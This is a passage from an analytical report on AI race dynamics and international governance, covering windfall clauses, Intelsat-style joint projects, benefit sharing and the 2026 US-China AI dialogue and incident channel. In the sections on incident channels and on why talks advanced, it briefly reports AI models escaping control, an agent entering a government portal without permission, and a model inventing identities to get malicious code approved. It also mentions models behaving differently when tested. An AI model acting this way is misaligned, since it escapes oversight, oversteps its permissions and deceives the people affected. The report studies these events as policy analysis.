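According to Dennis and colleagues, the treaty has also left lasting resentment between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but the same general-purpose AI model might help design both a medicine and a weapon.

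### The windfall clause

A company that signs a windfall clause promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous, for example a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Companies would sign before any of them had earned such profits, and because few expect to, the promise costs little to make. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed the clause in 2019, mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI fairly.

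Bova and colleagues asked whether the clause would also make a race safer. They added it to the Armstrong model, in which developers trade safety for speed. Each company pledges the same share τ of the prize, and the clause takes effect only if all of them join. A further variable, here called *d*, measures how bad a company considers giving the prize to good causes, compared with a disaster. If *d* is 0.3, a dollar given away is worth 70 cents to the company. The clause multiplies the enmity between companies by

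*(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)*

A larger pledge makes this fraction smaller, as long as *d* is below 1. Losing to a rival hurts less if the rival will give most of the prize to causes the loser also values, so companies cut fewer corners.

Consider two companies that know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 0.5, a capability range μ of 2 and a *d* of 0.3. The model's formulas give these averages:

| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
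|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 |

In this example, each company does best by promising to give all its profits away, because avoiding a disaster is worth more to it than those profits. A full pledge is worthwhile only if the company values a dollar given to the causes at 58 cents or more. In a more dangerous race, with five companies and a μ of 1, about 20 cents is enough, but a company that cares only about its own profits would never sign.

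Companies might also join after they have learned who is ahead. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.4. With *d* still at 0.3, a pledge of 68% would allow it to develop AI with complete safety and raise its expected payoff from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. A leader so far ahead that it can already develop AI with complete safety would gain nothing by joining.

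Bova and colleagues conclude that an early promise is credible, since companies would seldom want to abandon the clause in the middle of a race. However, this does not show that the winner would pay afterwards, because once a company has won safely, the danger that made the clause worthwhile is over and the company only has the payment left to make. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Their model also leaves out governments.

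OpenAI's history shows how such a commitment can weaken as it becomes more valuable. The company originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the arrangement to attract more investment.

### Jointly owned projects

When countries own an AI project together, each already holds a share, so nothing has to be transferred to them after it succeeds. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals ranging from a shared safety laboratory to a Multinational AGI Consortium. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy advanced systems and distribute them to countries unable to build their own. The paper only speculated that such a body might also calm competition between states.

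In the RAND researchers' example, two countries that split the proceeds of a joint project would each receive 6, but a member that secretly built AGI by itself would receive 7. Joint ownership therefore leaves the temptation to race in place unless the members can also detect and punish private projects. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* accepts this point and argues that most of the gains come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI development and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

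The research organisation Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Members contributed capital and paid for the service, and in return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology. Votes depended on how much each member used the system. The United States began with about 60% and could never fall below 50.5%, but major decisions also needed at least 12.5% from other members, so it had to win the support of some European countries.

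Intelsat launched a satellite within a year of its founding and covered every continent by 1969. Its founders negotiated the first agreement quickly because they left the hardest questions for later. A new agreement capped the American vote at 40% from 1973. The arrangement shows that a country with a large technological lead may give up some control in exchange for money, legitimacy and partners.

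Intelsat offers much less evidence about how to end a race between rivals. The United States created it partly to beat the Soviet Union in a contest for prestige and influence, and the Soviet Union launched its own system in 1971. Armed forces also kept separate satellites. When the Cold War ended, the United States lost much of its interest in Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

A similar AGI project would probably unite American allies against China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that an allied project could gain a lead large enough to take its time over safety. The project would at least end any racing among its members. But China would still have the same reasons to compete, and perhaps more if the project excluded it. Including China would address the main rivalry, though the members would then have to agree on where to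 put the computers, since the host country could seize them.

The allies' bargaining power is uncertain. If Washington excluded them, they could put their money and talent into their own project. The paper notes that the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, but such a project would probably not be a credible threat, according to the paper. European governments considered a rival satellite system in the 1960s, found that they lacked the technology, and accepted the best terms they could get.

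### Paying rivals and helping poor countries

The moral case for sharing AI's benefits does not depend on how sharing would affect a race. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI, because inventors build on knowledge created by people all over the world and because it is unfair that a person's prospects depend so heavily on where they were born. In their view, developers may deserve a larger share than others, but not all of the benefits.

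The paper, published in July 2026, contrasts the obstetric forceps with Volvo's three-point seat belt. A family of London surgeons kept the forceps secret for more than a century, and many people died as a result, whereas Volvo let every carmaker use its seat belt for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, leave open how AI companies and governments should share the benefits. They doubt that markets alone will be enough and mention the UN secretary-general's call for a global AI fund.

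Under this moral case, most help would go to the people who need it most, including the one in ten who live on less than $3 a day, whereas a strategy to prevent racing would favour countries that are nearly able to compete. The poorest countries have no AGI programme to give up, so paying them does not change what the United States or China gains by coming first, unless the money comes out of the winner's gains. They can still help, for instance by refusing to host data centres for developers who want to escape an agreement.

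Aid can become part of the rivalry. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that competition between the United States and China strongly influences how the benefits of AI spread. Dennis and colleagues expect leading states to offer access in return for diplomatic support, including support for export controls against the other side. A leading state could also gain bargaining power by restricting trade and then easing the restrictions in exchange for concessions.

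Paying a rival would change the leaders' incentives directly, but it is politically harder, and concern about relative gains increases the payment needed. Suppose each country again subtracts half a point for every point by which it trails. The transfer in the first example then has to exceed 2 instead of 1. If the loser is worried about a military gap that money cannot close, the transfer has to exceed 3.

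For this reason, Justen distinguishes ordinary benefit sharing from "power-sharing", which would change the balance of power between the United States and China. China might agree to stop developing its most advanced AI only if it received security technology or some control over how the United States used its own AI. But a country that gains power from an agreement is better placed to race if the agreement fails. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically.

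Defensive technology may be the easiest thing to share with a rival. The United States already gives China data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, even though the two governments trust each other little. Sharing tools that protect computer networks or detect new diseases could make coming second less frightening without helping the follower much in reaching AGI. The country sharing them would need to choose some of these tools carefully, because software that finds security flaws to fix them can also help an attacker.

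## What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Neither country has accepted a limit on AI development, and international bodies have not set one.

### From Geneva to Washington

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no joint statement, shared project or new rules in what the two governments published afterwards. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

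Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing on AI, as Stan reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

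Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and each government published its own account of the results. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for "SI incidents", and said the next exchange in the dialogue would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council described the same dialogue and channel but wrote "AI" throughout and said the next exchange would be "in November". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

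The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. American officials' remarks since September suggest that they mean AI in general. If they adopted researchers' narrower meaning, the channel would cover only systems that do not exist yet.

A larger gap is that the White House did not define what counts as an incident, as Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). It is also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

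### What an incident channel can do

If the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 had attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might have thought the American government was behind it. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that rivals could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. A prompt warning could prevent such a mistake.

The value of a warning depends on how reliably each side sends one. Suppose a government faces 100 attacks from its rival's computers, of which 50 are accidents and 50 are deliberate. The rival sends a warning for every accident, and also for ten of the deliberate attacks, which it falsely claims were accidents. Ten of the 60 warnings are therefore false, so a warning lowers the chance that an attack was deliberate from 50% to 17%.

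Now suppose the rival reports only half its accidents. A warning is then less reassuring, since 29% of warnings are false. When no warning comes, the chance that the attack was deliberate rises to 62%, so the government has more reason to retaliate than it would without the channel. A channel the two sides use only when it suits them could therefore make some crises worse.

Governments will often be tempted to stay silent about accidents. A government that reports an escaped model reveals that one of its developers has a model able to escape, and perhaps how it escaped. Companies may also hide accidents from their own governments.

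Chinese negotiators seem to recognise the problem. Before the November exchange, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described their plans in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss in their November AI dialogue"). The two sides would first try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what should happen to a side that failed to report.

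Even with such rules, the channel would not limit development. A country could comply fully by reporting every accident promptly while training ever more powerful models. The first warning might also come too late if an accident could not be contained.

### What happened in November

On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the US and Chinese governments had held technical-level conversations about AI but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

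In a speech in New York the same day, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would share ways of testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to exchange pre-release testing practices, but the dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

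Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange they had planned. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next") still described it as scheduled for that month. Neither government is known to have published an agreed definition of an incident or a set of reporting rules.

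After their meeting, Trump said he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

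China's official news agency gave a vaguer account, republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). It reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, but it did not mention a military pledge. The difference matters because a government can keep a general promise of human control while automating much of its army.

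*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military pledge would work. An officer's approval of a machine's list of targets in a few seconds might count as human involvement, and outsiders could hardly check how much thought the officer had given it. The pledge could still reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it would not restrict the models that either country builds.

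### The summits turn from safety to impact

The most public attempt at a wider agreement began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration set no limits on AI development, but it remains one of the clearest statements of the danger that both leading countries have signed.

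At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Z.ai, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This came closer to a limit than anything governments had promised, but each company chose its own thresholds, and three have since reserved the right to relax their safeguards if rivals do.

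The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Chesterman reports that many attendees found it more like a trade show promoting AI than a forum on managing it. Britain and the United States also renamed the safety institutes they had launched after Bletchley.

India called the New Delhi summit of February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. Safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes, alongside others such as skills, economic development and wider access to AI resources. The agenda included more of what poorer countries had been asking for. But a broader agenda also gives the few governments that could restrain frontier development less time to discuss doing so.

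### What the UN and China offer poorer countries

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research on AI's risks and benefits without telling governments what to do. The Assembly scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian AI, so they don't cover the military rivalry between the United States and China.

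The panel could help governments without AI laboratories judge claims from countries and companies that have them. Lewis, whose objections to arms control appear below, thinks negotiators lack the data they need, and independent assessments could supply some of it. The dialogue is open to every UN member, including the many that have had no part in the main governance initiatives. But neither body has a mandate to inspect data centres, restrict training or distribute chips.

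In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share China's experience and technology, especially with developing countries. Countries that can't afford American services may benefit from open Chinese models and help using them. The organisation would also give China more influence over standards and create customers for its companies. Li did not propose that it limit frontier development.

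So far, poorer countries have gained training and seats at meetings, but much less money or computing power. Chesterman writes that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution. The secretary-general's global AI fund is still only a request, the American pledge of 2024 was small, and China has few chips to spare.

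### How far this is from an agreement to slow down

An agreement can restrain a race only if its parties share a view of the risk, define a limit, verify compliance, impose consequences for cheating and divide the gains so that each has a reason to stay.

| What an agreement needs | The United States and China | Summits and UN bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared view of the risk | Both say humans must stay in control, but they have published no common list of severe risks | The Bletchley signatories accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
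| Defined limit | None on development. Humans must be involved in major military operations, according to Bessent | None on states. Companies set their own thresholds |
| Verification | None, though the two sides plan to exchange testing methods | None. The UN panel assesses research and does not inspect |
| Consequences | None, though Chinese negotiators have raised penalties for not reporting incidents | None |
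| Distribution of gains | None for AI | Mostly training, discussion and promises of wider access |

The strict treaties that researchers have drafted would fill in all or most of these rows, but no government has adopted one.

The entry for a shared view of the risk is the most encouraging, but even there agreement is limited. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said in October that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI. His reasons were that the two countries see the risks differently and that data for such negotiations is lacking, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic.

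### Why talks advanced in 2026

Accidents made the danger easier to imagine. Besides the July breakout, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes an OpenAI agent that in June got into an Australian government portal without permission. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a British security test and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. A researcher then resigned publicly from Anthropic, and the heads of several leading companies called for stricter rules.

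Neither government welcomed these calls at first. Trump described fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States. Each side thus suspected that a slowdown would favour the other. A dialogue and a warning channel avoided that problem because neither requires a country to slow down.

The leaders' schedule also helped by giving officials regular deadlines. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan, speaking at the Brookings Institution, argues that approval from the top in Beijing matters a great deal on the Chinese side. But AI shares the agenda with tariffs, farm exports and Taiwan, and a quarrel over any of these could interrupt the talks, as could an attempt by either side to trade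 safety for a concession elsewhere.

### What still blocks binding terms

The American government objects to binding international rules on principle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations intended to control and suppress the technology.

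Xi has sounded more willing to coordinate, but he has not publicly offered to limit Chinese development. He risks little by sounding cooperative while Washington rules out a treaty. An American offer would show whether Beijing is prepared to accept inspectors and a slower pace.

The two sides are still competing while they talk. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He insisted that the military pledge had nothing to do with this competition. Keeping the two separate makes small agreements easier to reach, but it means the negotiations don't cover the speed of development, which is the main cause of danger in formal models of the AI race.

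Chesterman, like Chatham House, thinks major change usually requires a crisis. He allows for exceptions, notably the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which governments agreed on fairly quickly. In his view, AI is developing fast, but governments do not agree on the problem and do not want to act together.

### A first step, or permission to continue

Supporters of the dialogue say governments have to start with what they can accept. Chan recommends "selective sharing", in which the two sides first share limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests starting with narrow technical problems, such as models that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

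Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the same audience as Chan that technical exchanges could improve safety before either country accepts binding restraints. Engineers could compare methods for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, or for building test environments that models cannot escape. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier to sustain.

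The opposite worry is that talks give governments something to announce while the race continues. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both value AI for competing globally (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

In the RAND model, a successful channel could even weaken restraint. In the earlier trust game, racing did 5 points of harm to each country, some of which could come from war. Suppose a reliable channel prevents enough misunderstandings to reduce the harm to 3.5. If both countries race, each now gets 2.5 points instead of 1. But a country that races alone gets 6.5, more than the 6 it would get from joint restraint, so the trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

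This drawback arises only if the countries would otherwise have held back. The United States and China are not holding back now, so a working channel would make their race less dangerous without weakening any restraint. The talks could also change what each government believes. If American and Chinese testers found the same dangerous behaviour in their own countries' models, officials who expect no disaster would find the evidence harder to dismiss. That would require the two sides to exchange test results, but Bessent has so far promised only an exchange of methods.
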